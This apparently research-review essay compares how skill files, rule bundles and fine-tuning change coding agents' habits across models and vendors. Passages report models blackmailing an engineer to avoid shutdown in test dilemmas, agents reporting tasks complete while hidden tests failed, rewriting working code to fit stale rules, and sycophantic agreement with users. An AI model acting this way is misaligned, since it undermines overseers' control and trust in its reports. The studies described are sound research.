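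All nine gains are positive, so on average the skills did transfer. In every harness, GPT-5.5 started from a higher pass rate than Qwen and also gained more, so the skills widened the gap between the two models.

The results for single tasks are less reassuring. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in at least one combination and lowered it in at least one other. Luck must explain some of these reversals. If an agent solves a task half the time and the skill has no effect, three runs with the skill and three without will still produce different pass rates about two-thirds of the time.

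On a scheduling task called `exam-block-sequencing`, DeepSeek in Codex succeeded in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them, and luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The task allows approximate methods, and DeepSeek used one in a successful run. The skills, however, put integer programming first, an exact method that is harder to set up and can take very long to compute. In one failed run, DeepSeek made an error in the formula, fixed it, and spent the remaining time debugging the search. The same advice was sound for GPT-5.5, which could recognize when to abandon it. With the same skills in the same harness, GPT-5.5 passed all three runs. Its solver also broke down once, but it switched to an approximate method and delivered a valid schedule.

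Han and colleagues found even less agreement between models. They compared the effects of 98 skills across four combinations of model and harness: GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, Kimi K2.6 in Codex, Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The correlation between any two combinations lay between −0.11 and 0.21, so a skill's effect in one was almost no use for predicting its effect in another. For 40 of the skills, the effect on Kimi changed sign when only the harness changed.

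These data are weak evidence that real effects don't transfer, because they show few effects that could. Most of the measured effects were close to zero, and effects that are mainly noise can't correlate. Six skills had a positive effect in all four combinations and five had a negative one in all four, but random signs would produce about six of each. The two skills with convincing effects suggest that real effects do transfer, since `viper-configuration` helped by between 10.3 and 22.0 points in every combination and `asyncio-patterns` hurt by between 16.1 and 18.6.

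A skill can also harm only one model. The skill `github-actions-templates` lowered Haiku 4.5's score by 22.8 points, while the other three combinations lost nothing on average. In one task, the instructions named the folder where the agent should put four new files. Haiku used that folder without the skill and passed all 16 checks, but with the skill it copied the location from a template in the skill and failed 14. A developer who had tried this skill only on Kimi or GPT-5.4-mini would have had no warning.

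*SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a plan for a fuller comparison, but only the design is public so far. The plan is to run models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers in each of four harnesses, on research tasks from materials science and biology. The study will also compare hand-picked skills with skills that the agent must choose from an installed library. The latter is closer to how people use skills.

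### Skills tailored to one model and run on another

Unlike the skills in these tests, a published skill file is often tuned to a particular model, because its author adjusted it until it worked on the model they use. Researchers have reproduced this tuning with automatic methods, in which a model drafts a skill, an agent tries it on a task, and the model rewrites it after each failure.

In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 developed skills for 85 SkillsBench tasks. One session of the model wrote and used each skill, and a separate session wrote tests and reported faults. Whenever the work passed those tests, the benchmark's hidden test returned only a pass or fail, up to five times per task. Opus's pass rate rose from 30.6% to 71.1%. Six other models then used the finished skills.

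| Model | Without skills | With Opus 4.6's skills | Gain in points |
| - | - | - | - |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6% | 65.0% | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 63.1% | 43.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 54.5% | 44.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 8.4% | 50.8% | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0% | 48.8% | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9% | 43.1% | 38.2 |

When GPT-5.2 developed its own skills by the same method, it reached 69.8%, a gain of 40.2 points. The borrowed skills gave it a gain of 35.4 points, or 88% as much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skills encode the structure of the tasks rather than the quirks of one model.

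That may be true, but the test made transfer easy because the six models did the same tasks on which Opus had developed the skills. Material close to a worked solution will help almost any model that can follow it, and the packages could include finished scripts, which do the same thing whichever model starts them. A developer who installs a skill will use it on tasks its author never saw. *SkillGen* (Ma and colleagues) tested automatically written skills on new tasks, and average gains for eight models were only 3.3 to 10.1 points, even though each model used skills made for it. The paper also reports that its skills transfer between models. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap in gains is wide enough to suggest that much of the improvement in *CoEvoSkills* is specific to its tasks.

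### A worked example

In *SkillRevise*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) compared borrowed and tailored skills on four models. In their method, GPT-5.5 writes a first skill for a task. If the agent fails with it, GPT-5.5 diagnoses the failure from the record of the run and revises the skill, up to three times. In one task, the agent had to speed up a shop's checkout page. With the first skill, the page took 916 milliseconds, over the limit of 800. The agent passed with the revised skill, which had it measure where the time went, make the smallest fix that addressed the problem, and rerun the failing check before any others.

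GPT-5.5 wrote every model's skills. It revised a "tailored" skill in response to failures by the model that would use it, and a "borrowed" skill in response to its own failures. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the four other models ran in Claude Code, so the borrowed skills moved between harnesses as well as between models.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 of 57 tasks without a skill, 41 with tailored skills (25 more), and 33 with borrowed skills (17 more). The borrowed skills produced 68% (17/25) of the gain from tailored skills. The last column of the table shows this percentage for each model.

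| Model in Claude Code | No skill | Borrowed skill | Tailored skill | Borrowed share of the tailored gain |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 17/25 = 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 13/24 = 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 5/20 = 25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 3/17 = 18% |

Opus and Kimi solved the same number of tasks unaided, but with the same skill files tuned on another model, Opus solved 17 more and Kimi only 3 more. Kimi was running in Claude Code, where the Tessl study also found that it followed skills poorly. In OpenHands, Kimi gained more than 20 points from the SkillsBench skills. Nobody has tested whether the harness causes the difference, but a team that uses Kimi in Claude Code has two reasons to expect little from a skill tuned on another model.

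The percentages are rough, with some sources of error raising them and others lowering them. Liu and colleagues chose the 57 tasks because GPT-5.5 had solved them, so every borrowed skill came with a recorded success. There would probably have been less to borrow on the remaining tasks, so this selection makes transfer look better than it is.

The scoring of tailored skills makes transfer look worse. Each skill could be revised up to three times, stopping at the first success, so a model with tailored skills had up to four attempts at each task. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will succeed at least once in four attempts 76% of the time, even if the revisions don't improve the skill.

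This is a serious problem for *SkillRevise* in particular. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied *SkillRevise* to 52 SkillsBench tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with a first-draft skill. The method recovered 17 of them. In three more rounds of all 52 tasks with the final skills frozen, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 7.3 tasks per round, compared with 7.0 with the unrevised first drafts. Only 41.2% of the original successes persisted. Tan and colleagues have a rival method to promote, but the replay is a fair test, and it suggests that a good part of the "tailored gain" in the table comes from extra attempts.

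The baseline for Opus is oddly low too. Liu and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 solved 19% of all 86 SkillsBench tasks without skills, while Li, Liu and colleagues measured 43% for the same model and harness on a largely overlapping set. The two teams must have configured the model differently. Starting so far below its usual level gave Opus more room to improve, so the 17 extra tasks may overstate what it would gain from borrowed skills in ordinary use.

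Tan and colleagues tested whether skills revised with their own method transfer between models. The method's recoveries held up better, with 86.1% persisting when GPT-5.5 repeated the tasks. On the same 52 tasks, which GPT-5.5 had at first failed, they gave GPT-5.5's revised skills to two other models for a single run. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 tasks with GPT-5.5's skills and 26 with skills revised on its own runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 and 22, respectively. Each model solved 9 with the first-draft skills it had written itself.

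Relative to those first drafts, the borrowed skills delivered 8/17, or 47%, of the gain from tailored skills for Opus and 9/13, or 69%, for DeepSeek. Both shares would be lower if measured from no skill, because the first drafts did worse than no skill. In *SkillRevise*, by contrast, Opus got more out of borrowed files than DeepSeek did. The Opus version, DeepSeek's harness and the choice of tasks all changed between the two experiments, so the results don't yet show that either model is better at using borrowed skills. In both experiments, borrowed skills helped every model tested, and tailored skills helped more.

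Software engineering looks less favorable. Liu and colleagues also ran 70 hard tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench using GPT-5.5's first drafts of the skills, before any revision. This resembles ordinary use, since most people install a file that nobody has tuned on their agent. The drafts took Qwen3.6-Plus from 22 solved tasks to 26, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 23 to 28, and GPT-5.5 itself from 28 to 29. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25 to 23. Opus 4.7, the best of the five models without skills, fell from 32 to 23 and tied for last. After up to three rounds of revision on its own failures, it solved 31, still one fewer than without skills. These are single runs, so small changes mean nothing, but the strongest model's loss of nine tasks is a reason to doubt that a capable model will simply ignore advice it doesn't need.

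### Knowledge about a task and habits of work

Most of the skills in these experiments supply knowledge about a task, such as which library to use, how a file format works or which method suits a calculation. Behavioral bundles mainly prescribe habits, so these results may not apply to them.

One skill in SWE-Skills-Bench happened to work by changing a model's habit. The skill covers Vitest, a program that runs tests for JavaScript projects, and the projects came without the necessary tools installed. Without the skill, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the tools in only four of ten tasks and handed in code for the other six without running the project's tests. With the skill, it installed the tools and ran the tests in all ten, and the share of checks it passed rose by 41.3 points, the largest gain Han and colleagues recorded for any skill in any combination.

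In the other three combinations, the skill's effects were +0.6, +8.0 and −9.5 points, none of them statistically significant. Those agents had installed the tools in nine or ten of the ten tasks without being told, so the skill had little or nothing to add, even when they followed it faithfully. With `viper-configuration`, by contrast, agents in all four combinations had room to improve. A file that teaches a habit helps only models that lack it, so its author can see a large improvement on one model that users of another model will not.

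Of the 98 skills, `tdd-workflow` is the closest match to a popular bundle. It is named for test-driven development, the test-first practice that Superpowers also requires. Its effect was +0.3 points on GPT-5.4-mini and −3.4 on Haiku 4.5. On Kimi K2.6, it was −1.8 in Codex and +13.0 in Claude Code. None of these differences is statistically significant, and ten tasks per combination are too few to establish whether the skill helps any model.

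Task success may also be the wrong measure for such files. Under the Karpathy-inspired rules, an agent should leave neighboring code alone and ask when a request is unclear. An automatic test of the finished feature will usually pass even if the agent also rewrote unrelated functions. An agent that stops to ask a question in an unattended benchmark gets no answer and may score zero. A bundle could therefore do what its users want on every model and still show no gain, or even a loss, in any of these experiments. To learn whether it works, researchers have to measure the behavior directly, such as how often the agent edits unrelated code or asks about unclear requests.

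## Do popular behavioral bundles change habits on more than one vendor's agent?

A behavioral bundle's effect depends on what the agent already does. The Vitest skill got GPT-5.4-mini to run a project's tests, but it made little difference to agents that already ran them. This matters more for a bundle, because it prescribes many habits at once and its users run agents from several vendors.

### Different starting points

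Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran 14 combinations of model and harness through the same small coding scenarios, three times each. In some scenarios, the user insisted on something that the repository's own documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how often, out of six chances, each combination went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did, and neither did Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness. Codex CLI did it all six times. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it three times in Gemini CLI and six times in OpenCode, which hints that the harness matters too, though a difference of three replies could be chance.

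Six replies per agent are too few to say "never". An agent that goes along 40% of the time would still speak up in all six replies about one time in twenty. But luck can hardly explain a difference between zero replies and six. A rule that requires the agent to point out contradictions could change Codex CLI's behavior a lot and Claude Code's almost not at all, so a developer who tried it only in Claude Code might well conclude that it was useless.

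Some of these differences come from training. In conversations without a coding harness, Parikh put models under social pressure, for example by having a user insist that 5 × 9 = 54. Newer models gave in less often than older ones, but how they resisted differed by company. Anthropic's models were more likely than the rest to warn of consequences and offer an alternative, while Google's cited their own nature or rules about three times as often as the average model.

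Each harness also adds its own instructions, and these now have almost no wording in common. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, installed 1,886 releases of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode, gave each the same one-line prompt, and intercepted the first request it sent to its model. In the latest releases, from August 2026, these requests were about 29,000 to 125,000 characters long, and the user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of each. At least 95% of the sentences and other short passages in each agent's instructions appeared in no other agent's.

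A bundle's rules are added to this text, and the same rule can repeat the vendor's instructions in one product and contradict them in another. The vendor's instructions can also change between releases. Many releases of Claude Code between 0.2.49 and 1.0.128 included an instruction not to add comments unless asked. Since release 2.1.154, the instruction has been to match the comment density of the surrounding code. Gemini CLI's developers revised its instructions because the agent could start making changes when the user had only asked a question. A bundle that requires the agent to wait for approval would probably have changed Gemini CLI's behavior more before that revision than after it.

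### Getting an agent to write the test first

On November 30, 2026, the news site Implicator published a test of five skills in 76 sessions of Codex and Claude Code. One was the Superpowers skill that has the agent write a failing test before the code. The agent showed a failing test first in 0 of 4 sessions without the skill and 4 of 4 with it, and one plain sentence of instruction had the same effect as the skill.

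The change is probably real, but four sessions are too few to estimate its size well. An agent that shows a failing test in half of its sessions would do so in all four about 6% of the time. Four sessions are also far too few to compare two vendors. The tasks were synthetic, and the agents ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before acting. McMillan's tests of the comment rule suggest that compliance may fall in longer sessions.

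Superpowers is a whole library of skills, but a developer who only wants tests written first can apparently get that from the plain sentence, which adds much less text to the context and takes a few seconds to read. The result doesn't make the rest of Superpowers redundant, since showing a failing test is only one of its steps.

Getting an agent to show a failing test first does not necessarily improve the software it writes. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial of test-driven development (TDD) with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent built small, medium and larger programs with and without instructions to work test-first in small steps. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs with no information about how the agent had produced them. Those built with TDD ranked slightly lower overall, although one came first in its batch after the author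 improved the instructions.

That ranking is weak evidence, partly because all three batches for the medium task reused the same two solutions built without TDD. If those two happened to be good, TDD would lose all three comparisons for the same reason. The effect on token use is clearer. Sessions with TDD used 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, though many of these were cheap repeated readings of the same context. No session followed the method perfectly. The agent sometimes skipped the failing test, or wrote so much code at once that the next test passed immediately.

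According to Opus's analysis of the records, agents without TDD instructions planned the whole design before writing anything, while agents following TDD made a series of small decisions and seldom revisited them. This may explain the slightly lower rankings, but the evidence is one model's analysis of a few sessions. The author expects the effects of such complex instructions to vary especially widely across models and releases, and has stopped telling agents to write tests first.

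### One sentence on two vendors' agents

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a much larger test of a one-sentence instruction in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with outdated instruction files. In one project, the instruction was to report messages with `print`, but all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code 2.1.302 and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI 0.163.0 each added a feature to every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency.

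| Behavior, without → with the sentence | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
| - | - | - |
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% → 94.4% | 0.8% → 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 → 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 → 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 → 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 → 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, the same outdated file caused different problems in the two agents. Claude Code usually pointed out the conflict but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI almost never mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs, a quarter of its total, it changed working code to fit the outdated rule. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

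With the sentence added, both agents behaved nearly alike. This is much stronger evidence than Implicator's that one instruction can change a habit on two vendors' agents, because each figure in the last two rows comes from 80 runs. The half of the sentence about reporting greatly changed Codex CLI's behavior but had no visible effect on Claude Code, which already reported nearly every conflict by default.

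However, the sentence was easy to obey. It settled whether the existing code or the file takes priority, and following the code takes no more work than following the file. Many habits in a bundle require the agent to do extra work or to stop before it has finished, so they may transfer less well.

### One rules file, four agents

A file with many rules leaves more room for agents to differ, because they have to decide which rule applies when two conflict. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave the same 278-word rules file to four agents. The file told them to act as senior engineers in a regulated financial and healthcare business and set rules for handling money, dates, passwords and other sensitive matters. Dhuri preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and the analysis code before running it.

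The agents worked on small web applications, each with a three-step task. Claude Code did 20 of them and the other agents did 12. They worked without a file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. The table shows the average share of hidden tests that the finished programs passed.

| Agent and model | No file | Neutral file | Rules file |
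| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code 2.1.307, Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Codex CLI 0.163.0, GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini CLI 0.65.0, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenCode 1.19.3, DeepSeek | 99.1% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Codex CLI lost almost a third of its score, while the other agents moved by less than 2.5 points. Since Codex CLI got a perfect score with the neutral file, the loss must come from the rules and not from having a file at all. Gemini CLI logged an older preview model in more than half of its steps.

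The cause was a rule about idempotency keys. If a customer's connection drops during a payment, the app may send the request again. When both requests carry the same unique key, the server can recognize the repeat and charge the customer only once. The rules file said that any code handling requests that might be retried must require such a key, and gave payment calls as one example. It also told the agent to implement exactly what each task asked. None of the tasks on which Codex CLI's score fell asked for a key.

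In one project, Codex CLI had to add a way to issue and list API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to one another. It made the server require an idempotency key with each request to issue an API key, and reported that all 17 tests passed. Dhuri's hidden tests, which followed the task description, did not send an idempotency key, so only one of the three passed. The next two steps built on the same code and had the same fault.

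Codex CLI's score fell in 6 of its 12 projects, and it mentioned the added requirement in its messages in all 6. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A human reviewer could have caught the problem from its messages, but the agents ran unattended.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible because almost any request can be retried, and another rule told agents to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement. But that rule also told them not to invent scope, and the other three agents followed the task. Dhuri had not planned the conflict between the idempotency rule and the task, and wrote the tests on the view that the task should take priority. Tests that applied the idempotency rule literally would have failed the other three agents, and a study that checked only compliance with that rule would probably have ranked Codex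 CLI first.

Each agent did each project only once under each condition, and the 11 misleading reports came from four projects, so nobody knows how often Codex CLI would repeat this reading. The study also couldn't test whether the file prevents the bugs it targets, because the agents wrote none of those bugs even without the file. In a separate part of the study, agents rarely attempted forbidden actions, and the runs were too few to show whether the file made a difference.

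Xu and Wu used the same version of Codex CLI with a closely related model, and it again applied a file's rules more widely than the task required. This is a reason to watch for the pattern in Codex CLI, but two studies of small artificial projects can't establish it as a general trait. OpenAI's models also don't follow every rule this consistently. They almost never obeyed the ban on AI contributions that Yang and colleagues put into AGENTS.md.

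### Does it matter whose habits the file describes?

A published bundle reflects how its author likes to work, so it might suit its author better than a stranger. Huang, Du and Lan (2026) tested this in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* with recorded sessions from 13 developers. Software used some of each developer's sessions to extract recurring preferences, such as how much to change at once or when to run checks, and wrote them into a skill of about 14 rules. An agent then repeated other tasks by the same developer, while a second model played the developer and asked for anything still missing.

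The main comparison used GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort in Codex CLI. The agent worked with no skill, the developer's own skill, another randomly chosen developer's skill, or a generic skill drawn from all 13 developers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored each result out of 100.

| Skill | Task score | Groups of test commands per run | Runs reporting successful checks | Tokens per run |
| - | - | - | - | - |
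| None | 65.3 | 0.56 | 43.1% | 442,000 |
| Developer's own | 67.6 | 0.97 | 58.9% | 597,000 |
| Another developer's | 67.8 | 0.86 | 54.1% | 521,000 |
| Generic | 68.4 | 0.93 | 57.4% | 644,000 |

All three skills got the agent to test more. It hardly mattered whose preferences they contained, and the generic skill did just as well when the researchers left out the target developer's sessions. The gains in task score were small, and only the generic skill's was statistically significant. Even that result deserves some caution, because the experiment's five repetitions used random splits of the same 206 sessions and so were not independent.

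The additional checking used between 18% and 46% more tokens and did not reduce the corrections the developer had to make. The simulated developer had to follow up in about 25% of runs without a skill and in 28% to 31% with one.

A developer's own skill may help more when the work is repetitive. On tasks that resembled at least six of the developer's earlier sessions, scores were 10.2 points higher with it than with no skill, and 5.7 points higher than with the generic skill. But this comparison covers only 12 tasks.

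These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who installs a stranger's bundle, because another person's working habits did about as well as the developer's own. They also suggest that such files may work largely by pushing the agent to be thorough in general, which a much shorter file might also do. However, every agent in the study ran an OpenAI model in Codex CLI, so the results can't show whether this works on another vendor's agent.

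The effect varied even among OpenAI's models. Huang, Du and Lan had two models write the skills and tested each set on four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The developer's own skill raised the average score in six of the eight pairings, but only one gain was statistically significant. With GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, skills written by GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score by 1.9 points, while skills written by GPT-6 Astra raised it by 3.3.

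### How much caveman saves

Anyone can check caveman's advertised 65% saving by counting output tokens. *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), from the programming-tools company JetBrains, tested the skill in Claude Code 2.1.200 with Claude Sonnet 5 on SkillsBench tasks at low reasoning effort. An extra instruction kept caveman active throughout. Across 82 tasks the agent did both with and without the skill, caveman reduced output from 592,000 to 542,000 tokens, a saving of 8.5%.

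This is probably because a coding agent's output is mostly code and commands, which caveman is designed to leave unchanged. If the skill shortens prose by 65%, an overall reduction of 8.5% means that prose made up only about 13% of the output. The advertised figure may therefore be right for chats that are mostly explanation but far too high for coding.

JetBrains found no sign that terse replies hurt the work. The score was the same on 64 tasks, higher with caveman on 8 and lower on 10. But the sessions cost more in total with caveman ($40.60) than without it ($36.39), because a single task ran far longer than usual and cost $8.29 instead of $0.33. The same task had also been expensive without caveman in an earlier trial, so the skill probably wasn't the cause. This kind of variation can easily hide a saving of a few percent.

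Other users report similar savings. Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, measured a 14% saving with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, though the agent used more tokens with caveman than without it in about a third of the tasks. The evidence for OpenAI's agent is only an impression. In Spatie's *Claude Talk Small. Code Still Big*, a developer who mostly used Codex with GPT-5.5 estimated savings of 5% to 20%, depending on the task.

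Caveman seems to change how both vendors' agents talk. JetBrains describes Claude Code's replies as unmistakably caveman, and the developer at Spatie enjoyed the same style on small jobs. The developer still preferred normal explanations for complicated changes because those explanations can reveal a wrong assumption before it gets into the code, a benefit that counting tokens or passed tests won't show.

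### Old instructions on new models

Vendors keep changing the habits that a bundle is meant to correct. In one of Parikh's tests, models chose between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat, after either a neutral question or a leading one that ended in "right?". In the Claude line, the leading question made early models agree 7 points more often and recent ones 32 points less often. In the GPT line, the effect went from 4 points more to 28 points less. A rule written to stop an older model from agreeing too readily would push a newer one even further toward disagreeing.

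Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed many such rules from its own product, cutting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old rules had guarded against the worst mistakes of earlier models, and some were wrong for particular requests. For example, a strict limit on comments didn't suit complicated code that needed a long explanation. Rules from different sources also contradicted each other. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to think more carefully about the conflict first.

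This is good evidence that instructions can outlive their purpose, though it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The cut is also smaller than it sounds, because the system prompt made up only 13% of the first request in the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured. Most of the rest described the agent's tools, and those descriptions also contain instructions about behavior.

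The result also does not justify cutting the same rules for every model. Anthropic made the change for its more advanced models, and an older or smaller model may still need the guidance. This is a problem for anyone who writes a shared bundle, because a rule that no longer helps Opus 5 may still help another company's model, and both receive the same file.

Addy Osmani, who maintains a popular collection of skills, argues in *Audit your Agent files* (2026) that an agent's configuration goes out of date as models improve and harnesses gain features. People also tend to add a rule whenever the agent makes a mistake, so the file grows and the agent follows it less well. Osmani now runs Claude Code's audit command every few weeks and reconsiders whether each instruction is still needed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, goes further and recommends deleting CLAUDE.md every six months, according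 to PostHog's *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md*.

Few teams seem to do this. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI tool configuration files had never changed after the day they were added. Osmani thinks many developers are afraid to delete instructions because the agent might get worse and they couldn't easily tell. Someone who installed a bundle has another reason to leave it alone, because removing a rule means maintaining a private copy or losing the change at the next update.

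A developer can test whether a rule still helps by running the same tasks with and without it on every agent the team uses. This requires more than a handful of tasks. JetBrains' first trial of caveman covered ten tasks and showed a saving of 29.5%, more than three times the saving in the full test.

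## Does fine-tuning keep behavior more consistent than an instruction file?

A team that has to retest its rules on every agent and after every release may want to train a habit into the model once instead. Whether the trained habit is more consistent than a file depends on where the team needs it to hold: in situations its author never thought of, throughout a long session, in new releases of the model, or in another vendor's model. Training has a real chance of beating a file in the first two cases, though less reliably than one might expect. It is hardly an alternative to a file for moving a habit between vendors.

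### Across situations

Anthropic's research on safety training provides detailed evidence on whether trained behavior carries over to new situations. When earlier research put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

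| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
| - | - | - |
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

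Training the model on thousands of good decisions in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. To produce them, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt to think carefully about rules and honesty, collected the model's answers, and deleted the instruction before training. A developer could turn an instruction file into trained behavior in the same way, by using the file to generate examples and then training the model on them without the file.

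The advice conversations were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. They still matched the best result with a small fraction of the data. Most of their effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

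The more important difference appeared in an automated audit that went beyond the three dilemmas. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehavior there, and the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model it had trained on test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

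According to Kutasov and colleagues, a similar gap caused the original problem. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, and what the model learned there did not carry over well to work with tools. When they trained a version of Claude Sonnet 4's base model on such chats, it improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas if the chats included descriptions of tools, even though it never needed the tools.

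These experiments cover only ethical choices in small and mid-sized Claude models, so they can't show how well a coding habit would carry over. They do suggest that a team could overestimate how widely a trained habit applies. A model trained on small Python projects to write tests first might do so every time when evaluated on small Python projects, but not at all in a large JavaScript repository.

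Anthropic's researchers have given mixed reports on how well alignment training generalizes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, reported better results. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents and in audits with longer conversations.

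Both results can be right. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see quickly whether a method worked, and they optimized for several benchmarks at once. Some habits in a behavioral bundle are equally easy to measure, such as writing a failing test before the code. It is harder to measure whether an agent asks questions at the right moments, and I expect training to go wrong there more easily.

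### The same skills as text and as weights

Comparing the two directly requires giving one model the same help, once as text and once through training. *SkillFM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reprints such results for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. In some runs the model had a written skill in its prompt, and in others it had undergone full fine-tuning on examples. LatentSkill, a method by Yu and colleagues, is a middle option that converts the text of a skill into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model without changing its original weights.

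The model did household tasks in a text game, such as heating an egg and putting it on a table, and answered questions by searching for information. Some tasks resembled the training material and others did not. The table's last two columns pool the published scores for two familiar and five unfamiliar question sets.

| Help given to Qwen3-8B | Household, familiar | Household, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
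| - | - | - | - | - |
| None | 43.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.2% |
| Skill as text in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 53.6% | 51.5% | 36.9% | 32.9% |
| Skill as an adapter (LatentSkill) | 74.3% | 69.4% | 37.9% | 34.5% |

Full fine-tuning clearly beat the instruction text on familiar questions but did slightly worse on new ones. On one unfamiliar set, the text raised the score from 26.8% to 39.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 25.8%. The household tasks show a similar pattern, though the text's lead on new tasks was only six tasks out of 134. This fits the Anthropic results, in which training worked best on cases similar to its own examples.

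The adapter is the strongest evidence for storing skills in weights. It did much better than the written skills on both familiar and new household tasks and on familiar questions, but only tied with them on new questions. An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at following written skills, in which case a stronger model would gain less from an adapter.

This comparison doesn't directly show whether fine-tuning keeps a coding agent's behavior more consistent, because the scores measure finished tasks rather than whether the model kept a habit. Fine-tuning on examples also may not teach exactly what the written skill says, and the comparison covers only one small model and no coding. To answer the question for coding agents, someone would have to teach the same habit to several vendors' models, once by prompting and once by fine-tuning, and count how often each agent kept it.

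### Over a long session

McMillan's comment rule provides the clearest evidence of how well coding agents keep following a loaded instruction as they work. Agents tended to follow the rule less as a session went on. About two-thirds of the sessions with the rule contained at least one miss, and in half of those the first miss came by the fourth function. After the first miss, agents still marked 55.0% of functions, so they followed the rule on and off from early in the session.

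McMillan points out that early and late failures to follow a rule need different fixes. If an agent breaks the rule at the start, the wording may be poor or the file may not have loaded. If it follows the rule at first but does so less as it works, something during the work is weakening the rule's effect.

As a conversation grows, models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated debugging job with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, broke almost no rules in 363 trials, so instructions in a context don't always fade. Behavioral bundles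 contain both kinds of rule. For example, the Karpathy-inspired file bans edits to unrelated code and requires the agent to state its assumptions. Whether the ban fades faster in real coding sessions is an open question, since leaving out bullet points is very different from leaving code alone.

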